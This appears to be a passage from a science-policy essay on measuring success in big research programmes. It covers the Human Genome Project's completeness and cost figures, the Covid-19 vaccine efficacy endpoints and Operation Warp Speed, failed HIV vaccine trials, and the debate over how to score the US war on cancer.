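NHGRI defines a draft as covering about 90 per cent of the genome at 99.9 per cent accuracy, and a finished sequence as covering more than 95 per cent at 99.99 per cent accuracy. The first draft had roughly 150,000 gaps. The finished version had a few hundred, and its error rate was about one in 100,000 bases, a tenth of the maximum the project allowed.

But the goal had changed slightly. In 1998 Collins and colleagues had promised the "complete" sequence, with any gaps that nobody could close labelled. The official list of results in 2003 gave the goal as 95 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome, and recorded that the project had sequenced 99 per cent of that part. This goal excluded long repetitive stretches, such as those around the middle of each chromosome, which the machines of the time could not piece together.

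About 8 per cent of the genome was still missing or unreliable until 2022, when the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium published a complete sequence. The consortium used newer machines that read much longer pieces of DNA, and added nearly 200 million bases. Its sample had no Y chromosome, which took another year to sequence. The success criterion of 2003 was precise, but the programme itself had chosen wording that its technology could meet.

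### The falling cost and the $1,000 genome

NHGRI kept counting bases after the project ended, and it uses the cost of reading a million of them at its centres to estimate the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome. In September 2001 a million bases cost $5,292 to read. A human-sized genome has about 3,000 million bases, and the machines had to read each part about six times for a reliable result, so the estimate was $5,292 × 3,000 × 6, or about $95m. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, 2026) gives the full series.

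| Date | Estimated cost per genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 |
| January 2014 | $4,008 |
| February 2019 | $989 |
| May 2022 | $525 |

If the cost had only halved every two years, the usual pace for computing power, a genome would still have cost about $78,000 in 2022. NHGRI's series, as given in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* (2023), ends that year. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, claimed $200 per genome as of 2024, but a company's price and NHGRI's estimate cover different things.

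NHGRI notes that the estimate leaves out quality checks, the development of new methods and most of the analysis. Since 2008 it has also assumed that researchers can line up their readings against the sequence that the project had already paid for. The newer machines read shorter pieces, so they have to cover the genome about 30 times instead of six. As a result, the cost of a million raw bases fell about 900,000-fold, while the cost of a genome fell about 180,000-fold. Quoting only the first figure would exaggerate the progress in sequencing whole genomes.

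The cost of sequencing a genome fell fastest after a change of technology. In January 2008 NHGRI began basing its figures on machines that read vast numbers of short pieces of DNA at once, and within two years the cost was a hundredth of its earlier level. NHGRI had been funding research on such methods since 2004, when a genome cost between $10m and $50m, according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. The institute asked for a hundredfold reduction in five years and another hundredfold in the five after that. The grants went to companies as well as universities and came with timelines and milestones, but they also supported risky ideas. One was to read DNA by pulling it through a tiny hole in a membrane. NHGRI had backed this idea since 1995, but no working machine reached the market until about twenty years later. Of the 67 researchers who received awards, 35 had never had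 an NIH research grant before.

Schloss, who led the programme and so is not a neutral judge, writes that it contributed to versions of virtually all the newer commercial sequencing methods. Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, also credited NHGRI's investments with seeding much of the progress. The grants probably deserve less credit for the drop in sequencing costs in 2008 than for what came later. Companies were already developing the machines behind that drop when the first awards went out, and the method that Illumina now sells began at the University of Cambridge in the 1990s, with private investors paying for much of its development. Few people would call the programme a failure, but it missed its target on NHGRI's own figures. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 7,000-fold between January 2004 and January 2014, instead of 10,000-fold, and did not drop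 below $1,000 until 2019.

### What the count left out

The agencies had justified the project by its benefits to health. In 1990 they wrote that it would help doctors understand and eventually treat many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. At the White House ten years later, Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases".

Progress was much slower than that. In 2010 Collins wrote in *Nature* that the project had not yet directly affected the health care of most people. That year Nina Paynter and colleagues tested whether 101 genetic variants that earlier studies had linked to heart disease could predict it in about 19,000 American women. After 12 years of follow-up, a score based on the variants added nothing useful to the ordinary risk factors. Researchers have since found more than 70,000 associations between variants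 and human traits, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand acknowledge that most remain poorly understood.

The benefits have become easier to see since then. Sequencing now gives many families a diagnosis for a rare disease and guides the treatment of some cancers. In 2023 British and American regulators approved a therapy for sickle cell disease that edits a stretch of DNA controlling the gene BCL11A. Genome-wide studies had led researchers to that gene about fifteen years earlier. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drug programmes supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. This progress still falls well short of covering most human diseases. The number of finished bases in 2003 was a highly valid measure of sequencing, but it had very little validity as a measure of health and could not have shown how long such progress would take.

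Estimates of the economic return are less reliable than the cost data. The best known comes from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, which calculated in 2011 that the project had generated $796bn of economic output by 2010, or $141 for every dollar invested. President Obama repeated the figure, rounded to $140, in his 2013 State of the Union address. A foundation connected to Life Technologies, which sold sequencing equipment, funded the study. Battelle added up the activity of the American genomics industry and its suppliers and credited all of it to the project, including any that would have happened without it. It also counted spending as a gain, so an expensive test that helped no patient would have raised the total. Kantor and Whalley, who did use a comparison group, found far smaller effects from the space race.

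In 2013, the economist Heidi Williams made a more careful comparison that addressed a narrower question. Celera had sequenced some genes before the public project did, and it restricted their use until the public version appeared, at most two years later. Williams found that those genes attracted 20 to 30 per cent less later research and product development than genes that had been public from the start. Her result suggests that the Bermuda principles were worth a good deal, though it does not give a value for the whole project.

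### Whether the count caused the speed

Before the project began, sequencing already had what Nelson and Sarewitz call a technical core, which more money could improve. Biochemists had had a standard method since 1977. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Human Genome Project*, a researcher could read only a few hundred bases a day by hand, but Leroy Hood had built an automated sequencer by 1986. The work was also easy to divide, since one laboratory could sequence chromosome 7 while another sequenced chromosome 20, and the results would fit together afterwards.

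*Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts one critic's argument that sequencing the genome needed no special programme because individual researchers would do it anyway, working as they always had. They probably would have eventually, but it would have taken much longer. Collins and Fink, in *The Human Genome Project*, credited the demand for large-scale sequencing with pushing engineers towards faster and smaller machines, and scattered small grants would not have created that demand.

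The rate at which costs fell is a rough test of whether closer measurement helped. *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology* gives the cost of sequencing a base as about $10 at the start of the project. By 1998 it was $0.50, a fall of about 31 per cent a year. Between 1998 and late 2002, when NHGRI was building and introducing its standard cost reports, the cost fell by about 34 per cent a year. The difference is too small to mean much, given how approximate the $10 figure is, and new machines could easily account for it. Because the project had a target for cost per base throughout, the comparison tests only the effect of closer reporting, not the effect of having a target.

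The project's 1998 plan allows a better comparison, because it set goals both for sequencing and for studying what genes do. The second goal was to "develop genomic-scale technologies", with no quantity or standard attached. The achievements listed for it in the official results include a 1994 method for making short strands of DNA and a 1996 tool for measuring gene activity, although the 1998 plan states that functional analysis had not been a goal in earlier years. Both inventions were useful, but because work finished two years earlier could satisfy the goal, managers could not use it to tell whether the new money was achieving anything. For sequencing, they knew in October 1998 that 94 per cent of the sequence was still to be done.

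## Covid-19 vaccines and the efficacy endpoint

Developers of Covid-19 vaccines had a measure of success much closer to people's health than a count of DNA bases. The endpoint of a medical trial is the event or quantity researchers use to judge the treatment, and they choose it before the trial begins. For most Covid-19 vaccines, it was a laboratory-confirmed case of the disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether Americans may use a vaccine, set the threshold for success in June 2020, and two vaccines had easily exceeded it by the end of the year.

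### How an event-driven trial works

The trial run by Pfizer, an American drug company, and its German partner BioNTech was event-driven, meaning that the main analysis would take place after a set number of cases instead of on a set date. The researchers randomly assigned about 44,000 volunteers, in equal numbers, to receive two injections of either vaccine or salt water. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, so a large difference in illness between them is very unlikely to have a cause other than the vaccine. Neither the volunteers nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine.

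The researchers also had to define a case. According to the FDA, a volunteer needed at least one of nine symptoms, such as fever or a new cough, and a positive test for the virus at about the same time. For the main result, the case had to occur at least seven days after the second dose. Such definitions can greatly change the measured efficacy. In January 2021 the Butantan Institute in Brazil announced that the Chinese vaccine CoronaVac was 78 per cent effective. Five days later it gave a figure of 50.4 per cent, which included very mild cases.

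Pfizer planned its final analysis for 164 cases, enough to give the vaccine a 90 per cent chance of passing if its true efficacy was 60 per cent. The company also planned interim analyses at 62, 92 and 120 cases. Each extra analysis gives a useless vaccine another chance to pass by luck, so the trial's protocol required stronger evidence to pass at the early ones.

| Cases in both groups | Most cases allowed in the vaccine group | Efficacy at that split |
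|---|---|---|
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% |
| 164 | 53 | 52.3% |

During the trial, an independent board of doctors and statisticians could see how many cases were in each group. It could recommend stopping if the vaccine seemed harmful or had almost no chance of meeting the efficacy endpoint. Pfizer's managers could not see the split, so they could not adjust the case definition to suit it. They did drop a planned interim analysis at 32 cases after talking to the FDA. The first analysis came in November 2020, at 94 cases, only 4 of them in the vaccine group.

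### The 50 per cent standard

The FDA's *Development and Licensure of Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked for an estimated efficacy of at least 50 per cent, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30 per cent. The confidence interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. Without the second condition, a small trial could have met the standard by chance.

The 50 per cent bar was a judgement. Peter Marks, the head of FDA's vaccine centre, said, "Can we show you some calculation of how we got there? No" (Mezher 2020, *Marks on COVID-19 vaccine efficacy, EUAs and challenge trials*). Marks thought that a vaccine passing a much lower bar might do very little. With a bar of 70 or 80 per cent, the country might have had no vaccine until most people had already caught the virus. FDA does not usually put such a number in its vaccine guidance, and Pink Sheet's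 *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* noted that doing so appeared to set a precedent. The agency later removed the number.

The FDA also declined to accept antibody levels in place of cases because nobody yet knew what level protected people, though it later approved Alzheimer's drugs based on a proxy measure. It recommended that every vaccine trial report results for a common definition of Covid-19 so that officials could compare vaccines when deciding how to use them.

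### From case counts to 95 per cent

Vaccine efficacy is one minus the ratio of two attack rates, where the attack rate is the share of a group that falls ill. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group became cases. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* gives the size of each group in the analysis, so the calculation is:

- Vaccine group: 8 ÷ 17,411 = 0.046%
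- Placebo group: 162 ÷ 17,511 = 0.925%
- Efficacy: 1 − (0.046 ÷ 0.925) = 0.95, or 95%

In *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine*, Polack, Thomas and colleagues gave a range of 90.3 to 97.6 per cent around their estimate of the vaccine's efficacy. If the vaccine had no effect, about 85 of the 170 cases would have occurred in each group.

An efficacy of 95 per cent means that vaccinated people had about a twentieth of the placebo group's risk of falling ill, not that 5 per cent of them fell ill. During the trial's short follow-up, fewer than one in 2,000 vaccinated people fell ill, and the vaccine prevented about nine cases for every 1,000 people who received it.

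Moderna, an American company with a similar vaccine, counted 11 cases in its vaccine group and 185 in its placebo group, an efficacy of 94.1 per cent. All 30 severe cases were in the placebo group. Two companies had run separate trials against the same standard and found almost the same efficacy, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Operation Warp Speed

On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The departments had committed about $13bn to vaccines by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

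Officials backed six candidates, two from each of three technologies. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter human cells. A viral-vector vaccine carries the instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the spike itself. Spreading the money across technologies protected the programme against a flaw in any one of them.

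Officials chose vaccine candidates before any efficacy results existed. They looked for good laboratory or early trial data and the ability to make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021, and they required a realistic prospect of an efficacy result by the first half of 2021. The endpoint therefore influenced the selection, because a promising vaccine that could not reach a large trial quickly did not qualify.

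Companies normally finish one stage of development before paying for the next, since each costs more than the last. Warp Speed paid for large-scale manufacturing during the trials, so the government would bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. It also bought doses in advance. Pfizer paid for its own trial, but in July 2020 the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95bn. It would pay only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the company delivered the doses. Few research funders can write their measure of success into a contract so directly.

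| Candidate | Technology | Estimated efficacy | US emergency authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | 95% | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 94% | December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | 66% | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | 76% | None |
| Novavax | Protein | 90% | July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | 58% | None |

The trials differed, so these figures are not a strict ranking. Janssen gave one dose instead of two and did not count mild cases, and Sanofi and GSK tested their vaccine later, against newer variants.

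The endpoint was more useful for deciding what to buy next than for finding outright failures in the government's own portfolio, because all six efficacy estimates were above 50 per cent. After the first results, the government raised its orders with Pfizer and Moderna from 100 million doses each to 300 million each by February 2021.

The endpoint did expose a failure in Europe. CureVac, a German company outside Warp Speed, also had an mRNA vaccine based on the spike protein, and the European Union arranged to buy up to 405 million doses. The vaccine's early results were good enough to justify a large trial, but *Viral vector and nucleic acid vaccines against COVID-19* reports that its efficacy in that trial was only 48.2 per cent. CureVac abandoned the vaccine in October 2021. Without a trial that measured actual illness, European governments could have given millions of people a much weaker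 vaccine than those already available.

Efficacy results could not speed up manufacturing. Moncef Slaoui, Warp Speed's scientific head, had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury judged roughly ten times too high. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, and GAO blamed shortages of factory space, materials and trained staff.

### Benefits and cost

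In a 2021 paper in *Health Affairs*, Sumedha Gupta and colleagues compared American states that vaccinated people quickly with those that did so more slowly. They estimated that vaccination had prevented about 139,000 deaths in the United States by 9 May 2021. Using standard government values for a life saved, they put the benefit at between $625bn and $1.4tn, which is 48 to 108 times the $13bn.

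That ratio overstates Warp Speed's return. The estimate covers everything that vaccination achieved, and some vaccines would have arrived without the programme, though probably later and in smaller quantities. The $13bn also leaves out later purchases. Hussain Lalani and colleagues calculated in 2023 that the government had spent $29.2bn on buying mRNA vaccines alone. Even so, if Warp Speed deserves credit for only a tenth of the lower estimate, its benefit was nearly five times the $13bn, counting only deaths prevented in the first five months.

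### Earlier research and a fast epidemic

Vaccine developers had a large head start. The coronavirus's spike protein changes shape easily, and a vaccine works better if the immune system learns to recognise the shape the protein has before the virus enters a cell. In 2017, researchers studying the related virus MERS reported that replacing two of the protein's building blocks held it in that shape. When Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, vaccine designers could make the same change almost at once. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had also discovered, in 2005, how to alter mRNA chemically so that it provoked less of a harmful immune reaction.

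Moderna injected its first volunteer on 16 March 2020, two months before Operation Warp Speed began. Sarewitz and Nelson would say the vaccine technology had a technical core that was ready for improvement. Most of the underlying discoveries had already been made, and the funding surge paid mainly for trials, factories and doses.

The epidemic also made the trials quick. Pfizer began enrolling volunteers in its large trial on 27 July 2020 and had its 170 cases by mid-November. If people had been catching the virus at a tenth of the rate, the company would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. NIH had earlier begun testing the efficacy of a Zika vaccine, in 2017, but that epidemic faded and left too few cases to judge the result.

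### The same kind of endpoint without a vaccine

HIV vaccine research had a similar endpoint but none of these advantages. Researchers randomly assigned volunteers, counted new HIV infections and calculated efficacy with the same formula, while independent boards monitored the results. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Funders spent more than $800m a year on the search through most of the 2010s, but no HIV vaccine has been licensed.

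| Trial | Year of result | Volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, mainly North America | 2003 | 5,403 | Efficacy 6% (range −17 to 24) |
| VAX003, Thailand | 2003 | 2,546 | Efficacy 0.1% (−31 to 24) |
| Step, the Americas, the Caribbean and Australia | 2007 | 3,000 | Stopped early; more infections among some vaccinated men |
| RV144, Thailand | 2009 | 16,402 | Efficacy 31% (1 to 52) |
| HVTN 505, United States | 2013 | 2,504 | Stopped early; 27 infections with vaccine, 21 with placebo |
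| HVTN 702, South Africa | 2020 | 5,404 | Stopped early; 129 with vaccine, 123 with placebo |
| Imbokodo, southern Africa | 2021 | About 2,600 | Efficacy 25% (−11 to 49) |
| Mosaico, Europe and the Americas | 2023 | About 3,900 | Stopped early; no protection |

RV144 is the only one of these trials in which the whole confidence interval for efficacy was above zero, but it would still have failed both parts of the FDA's standard for Covid-19 vaccines. Researchers spent years adapting its vaccine for southern Africa, and HVTN 702 then found that the new version did not prevent HIV infection. A trial with a valid endpoint can still mislead researchers when its result is weak enough to have been mostly luck.

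The main obstacle to an HIV vaccine is the biology of the virus. Most people recover from Covid-19, so researchers knew early on that the immune system could defeat the infection. Almost nobody clears HIV, so researchers have few natural examples of a successful immune response to copy. HIV also mutates very quickly and inserts its genes into the DNA of human cells, where they can stay hidden for life.

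The endpoint works well. One HIV vaccine after another had failed in trials that counted infections, but in 2024 the same kind of count showed straight away that the drug lenacapavir, injected every six months, was highly effective. None of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who received it became infected with HIV. The FDA approved it for prevention the following year.

A clear success criterion was not enough for HIV vaccine research, as with the later Moon programmes, but a shortage of money is a less likely explanation for HIV. The HIV trials are weaker evidence about whether a criterion raises the return on money, because their results came slowly. RV144 took six years from the first injection to the result, whereas Pfizer's Covid-19 trial took less than four months. HIV researchers had a good test of a finished vaccine but no reliable way to measure progress towards one.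 HIV funding also had a benefit that the count of infections does not capture, because NIH built its Covid-19 trial network partly from its HIV networks.

### What the endpoint left out

The Covid-19 vaccine trials were designed to measure whether vaccinated people fell ill, so they did not show how often those people caught and passed on the virus without symptoms. In a later Moderna trial that tested for infection, only 24 of 48 infected volunteers reported symptoms, according to *Efficacy of Messenger RNA–1273 Against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Acquisition*. The FDA's guidance had allowed companies to use infection as the main endpoint, but that would have required regularly testing tens of thousands of healthy people.

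Pink Sheet reported that some of FDA's advisers had objected to counting mild cases. They argued that a vaccine that only turned mild illness into infection without symptoms would achieve little if people could still spread the virus, and they preferred to count severe cases. That endpoint was closer to the aim of saving lives, but it would have been very slow. Only five of Pfizer's 170 cases were severe, so reaching 164 severe cases at that rate would have required a trial more than thirty times as large.

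The trials also ended too early to show how long protection lasted. When Pfizer applied for authorisation, it had followed only about half its volunteers for two months or more after the second dose. The FDA considered a median of two months the minimum follow-up for some confidence that protection was more than brief. *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* points out that a long blinded comparison became impossible once the vaccines were available and researchers offered them to the placebo groups. In the data Pfizer had collected by then, efficacy fell from 96 per cent in the first two months to 84 per cent after four. When the Omicron variant spread, British researchers found that two Pfizer doses gave 66 per cent protection against symptomatic illness after two to four weeks, but only 9 per cent after about six months. Protection against severe disease lasted much better.

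### The next generation of vaccines

In April 2023 the US government launched Project NextGen, a $5bn programme to fill these gaps. It aimed to develop vaccines that would protect for longer, work against more variants and block infection in the nose and throat.

Testing such vaccines is harder than testing the first ones. Most people now have some immunity, so there are fewer cases to count, and researchers often have to compare a new vaccine with an existing one instead of a placebo. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 330 infections to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent reduction in infections relative to the existing vaccine. That is twice Pfizer's planned total, and both groups would have some protection. Scientists also haven't agreed on an immune marker in the nose or throat that would let them run a smaller trial.

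The gap between the endpoint and public expectations also mattered politically. In July 2021 President Biden said that vaccinated people would not catch Covid-19, which no trial had shown and which soon proved false. In August 2025 President Trump's health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the government would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500m, arguing that these vaccines did not protect effectively against upper respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports warnings from experts that the cuts could set American science back. Kennedy relied on an outcome that the 2020 trials had not measured and left out the severe illness that the vaccines had prevented. But he had campaigned against vaccines for years, so better data on transmission might not have changed his decision.

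The government had already put $500m into an older method that uses whole, inactivated viruses, and planned to begin trials of a universal flu vaccine in 2026. In August 2025 it also told Vaxart, which makes a Covid-19 vaccine tablet, to stop enrolling volunteers in a trial. About half of the planned 10,000 had joined. Researchers could keep following those volunteers, but would have far fewer infections to compare.

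In May 2025 the FDA became stricter about evidence for Covid-19 vaccines in healthy people under 65. Its leaders said they would generally want new trials with illness as the endpoint before approving vaccines for this group, but would accept antibody data for older people and those at higher risk. The FDA then approved updated vaccines only for people over 65 and younger people with chronic conditions, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*.

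Work on new vaccines has continued. In *More Trials, More Results—and an Open Source mRNA Vax*, Bastian (2026) counted 11 trials in six countries that were recruiting or about to start in August. Bastian (2026) reported in *New NextGen Covid Vaccine Trials in Europe and the US* that two more followed in October: a late-stage European trial of a combined flu and Covid-19 vaccine, and a first-stage trial of an American vaccine against coronaviruses in general.

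## The war on cancer and the dispute over how to measure it

Unlike the Covid-19 vaccine trials, the American campaign against cancer began without an agreed definition of success, and researchers have argued ever since about how well it has worked. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971. According to the National Cancer Institute (NCI), he said at the signing that Congress would provide "whatever is necessary, for the conquest of cancer", but the Act did not define conquest.

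NCI is the part of NIH that leads federal cancer research. The Act let the NCI director plan a national programme and send budget requests straight to the President. It also created a three-person panel to assess progress every year. *Cancer Crusade* (2021), a history of the Act, describes a conflict between a public eager for results and scientists who knew how slowly research turns into treatment.

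The Nixon Foundation (2015) puts the approved funding at $400m for the 1972 fiscal year, rising by $100m a year until 1974. NCI's actual budget rose from about $230m in 1971 to about $815m in 1977, more than doubling even after inflation. It reached roughly $2.4bn by 1997 and passed $7bn in the early 2020s.

### Targets for the death rate

American officials have since set three well-known targets.

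| Target | Set by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the death rate by 2000 | NCI, mid-1980s | About 5% lower in 2000 than in 1985 |
| Eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015 | NCI, 2003 | Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015 |
| Cut the death rate by at least half by 2047 | President Biden, 2022 | Still open |

The target for 2000 was a good success criterion, since anyone could check it against death certificates, but it was far out of reach. The 2015 target covered suffering, which nobody had a way to measure, and many researchers thought the rest of it was impossible.

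Biden called his programme a Cancer Moonshot, after Apollo. The White House aimed to halve the cancer death rate, although *Helping a Cancer Moonshot Succeed* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) describes the aim as halving deaths. Halving the rate is much easier in an ageing country. The death rate has dropped by a third since 1991, but annual US cancer deaths have grown from about 530,000 in 1993 to a projected 626,000 in 2026.

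Halving the cancer death rate in 25 years requires a fall of about 2.7 per cent every year. The rate has fallen by an average of about 1.3 per cent a year since 1991, and at that pace it would fall by only 28 per cent by 2047. *Shooting for the Moon*, a Canadian study of a similar goal, estimated that prevention and screening could avoid about a third of projected cancer deaths by 2050. The rest of the reduction would have to come from new treatments.

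### Three ways of keeping score

Cancer statisticians mostly use three measures. Incidence is the number of new diagnoses per 100,000 people in a year. Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. Statisticians often report it as relative survival, which adjusts for the deaths expected from other causes among people of the same age. Age-adjusted mortality is the number of cancer deaths per 100,000 people in the whole population, recalculated as if the mix of ages had stayed the same.

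Bailar and Smith (1986), in *Progress Against Cancer?*, showed how much depends on the choice.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cancer deaths | 1962–1982 | Up 56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 1962–1982 | Up 25% |
| Deaths per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1962–1982 | Up 8.7% |
| New cases per 100,000, age-adjusted | 1973–1981 | Up 8.5% |
| Relative five-year survival | 1973–1978 | Up from 46.8% to 49.2% |

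Survival is the most flattering of these measures, and it can rise even when nobody lives longer. Suppose ten people have a cancer that will kill all of them at 70. Without screening, doctors find it at 67, when symptoms appear, and five-year survival is zero. With screening, doctors find it at 62. All ten are alive at 67, so five-year survival is 100 per cent, but they still die at 70. Statisticians call this lead-time bias. *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection* defines the lead time, which is five years in this example, as the gap between finding a cancer that has no symptoms and the point at which symptoms would have revealed it.

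Overdiagnosis, the discovery of cancers that would never have caused harm, has a similar effect. If 400 of 1,000 patients survive five years, the survival rate is 40 per cent. If screening then finds harmless cancers in another 1,000 people, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 70 per cent (1,400 of 2,000), even though the same 600 people have died.

Both problems affect real comparisons. In 2007 Rudy Giuliani, a former mayor of New York then running for president, said his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82 per cent in the United States and would have been only 44 per cent in England. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* attributes the gap to screening, which was common in the United States but not in Britain. Death rates from prostate cancer were nearly the same in the two countries.

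Stronger evidence comes from the early trials of lung cancer screening that Bailar and Smith cited. Researchers assigned people to screening or to a comparison group at random. They found more cancers in the screened group, found them earlier, and recorded much higher survival, but overall mortality hardly changed. (Later trials using CT scans did reduce lung cancer deaths.)

Incidence has problems too. Reported breast cancer cases jumped in 1974, after the wives of the President and the Vice President announced that they had the disease and many more women went for screening. There was no matching change in breast cancer deaths.

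### "Losing the war"

John Bailar, a statistician at Harvard who had once worked at NCI, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa preferred age-adjusted mortality for all cancers combined. They argued that death is the outcome people most want to avoid and that changes in diagnosis affect mortality relatively little. Combining all cancers also prevents anyone from quoting only the favourable results. They wrote that by this measure "we are losing the war against cancer", and that 35 years of work aimed mainly at treatment had been a "qualified failure". They wanted more research on prevention.

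The complaint predated the Act. McKenzie (1955), in *Treatment of Cancer and Mortality Rates*, described despondency in Britain that better treatment had not lowered the death rate. But Bailar and Smith published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* just after NCI promised to halve mortality. They also pointed out that NCI set its future target in terms of mortality but judged its past record by survival.

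Colleagues had suggested leaving out lung cancer, because smoking was driving it up. Without lung cancer, cancer mortality had fallen by 13 per cent since 1950 instead of rising by 8. Bailar and Smith replied that, in fairness, stomach and cervical cancer should also be left out, because they had declined for reasons that had little to do with treatment. Without all three, the rate had fallen only from 130.1 to 128.9 per 100,000 in thirty years.

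NCI's officials replied that mortality figures arrive too late. Peter Greenwald, who ran its prevention division, said that 18 per cent of the women who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972, according to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986). James Holland, a pioneer of chemotherapy, added that the main advance against breast cancer, giving drugs after surgery, dated from the mid-1970s and had been slow to reach ordinary hospitals. Bailar and Smith answered that most cancer patients who die do so within two or three years of diagnosis, so any large improvement should already have shown up. They admitted that breast cancer was the main exception.

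Other critics objected to adding all ages together. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas calculated that between 1950 and 1980 cancer mortality had fallen in every age group they examined below 50. Among people aged 30 to 34 it had dropped by 31 per cent, from 25.1 to 17.3 per 100,000. Bailar and Smith replied that this saved about 8 lives per 100,000, while the rate among people aged 65 to 69 had risen by 125 per 100,000. An official at the FDA suggested counting the years of life lost to cancer before age 65, a measure that was improving. Bailar and Smith objected that this would give no weight to anyone who died later. Better data could settle the argument about delay, but not how much a death at 35 matters compared with one at 75.

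The Senate eventually asked NCI to convene a committee on how to measure progress against cancer. The committee reported in 1990, nearly two decades after the Act, and recommended looking at mortality, incidence and survival together, along with early signs such as falling tobacco use and advances in knowledge that might prove useful later. The last category is hard to check. When Fortune (2004) asked dozens of researchers, doctors and officials why the country was not winning, most were optimistic because they thought the grim statistics did not reflect how much scientists had learned.

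### The second round

In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Heather Gornik (1997) found that age-adjusted cancer mortality in 1994 was still 6 per cent higher than in 1970, though 1 per cent below its 1991 peak. Since 1970, mortality had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20 per cent among older people. They called the effect of new treatments on mortality "largely disappointing" and again asked for a shift towards prevention.

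Even the size of the recent fall was in dispute. The National Cancer Institute (1997) had calculated a drop of 2.6 per cent for roughly the same period. Part of the difference from Bailar and Gornik's figure probably came from the standard population used to adjust for age. Bailar and Gornik used the population of 1990, while officials had used those of 1940 and 1970, when Americans were younger. A younger standard population gives more weight to the ages at which mortality was falling.

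Richard Klausner, NCI's director, answered them before a Senate committee (Klausner 1997). He agreed that lower mortality should be the "ultimate goal", but said that cancer is many diseases and that totals hide what is happening in each. He also mentioned gains that death rates do not measure, such as surgery that leaves patients with their voices or limbs. He said the institute already spent 38 per cent of its budget on prevention and 35 per cent on research into treatment. The prevention figure included research into the causes of cancer. Bailar had suggested two-thirds for prevention, but when The Cancer Letter asked where the figure came from, he called it a "rubber number".

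In 1986 Greenwald called the target of halving cancer mortality by 2000 achievable. Bailar and Smith called it unrealistic, and they were right. But Holland was right about breast cancer, whose death rate began to fall around 1990. Klausner attributed most of that fall to drugs given after surgery.

### Whether survival tracks mortality

*Are increasing 5-year survival rates evidence of success against cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) tested survival as a proxy for progress by comparing changes in the 20 most common solid tumours between 1950 and 1995. Five-year survival rose for all 20, by between 3 percentage points for pancreatic cancer and 50 for prostate cancer, while mortality fell for 12 and rose for 8. There was zero correlation between the changes in survival and in mortality, although the cancers with the largest gains in survival should have had the largest falls in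 mortality if better survival meant fewer deaths. Gains in survival did correlate with rises in incidence (0.49), as one would expect if doctors were finding more early or harmless cancers.

In a reply with the same title, the Columbia University economist Lichtenberg (2010) argued that deaths depend on how many people get a cancer as well as how many survive it, so a rise in cases can hide a real improvement in treatment. Survival and mortality were clearly related in both the United States and Australia after he allowed for incidence. He estimated that better survival had lowered American cancer mortality by about 15 per cent between 1976 and 2002.

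Lichtenberg's results also suggest that much of the measured gain in American survival was not real. If the whole gain had been real and the data perfect, a 10 per cent drop in the share of patients who die within five years would reduce mortality by about 10 per cent, with incidence held constant. His American estimates imply a reduction of only 1 to 1.5 per cent, and his Australian estimates imply 4.5 to 8 per cent. He pointed to sampling error, which probably explains some of the shortfall, but lead-time bias and overdiagnosis would produce the same pattern.

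Maruvka, Tang and Michor (2014), in *On the Validity of Using Increases in 5-Year Survival Rates*, measured progress by dividing mortality by incidence. The death rate alone can miss progress when diagnoses increase. Between 1975 and 2000, the US death rate from non-Hodgkin lymphoma rose from 5.6 to 7.9 per 100,000, but diagnoses rose faster, from 11 to 20 per 100,000, so deaths per diagnosis fell from 0.51 to 0.40. The cancers with the largest increases in survival also had the largest falls in deaths per diagnosis.

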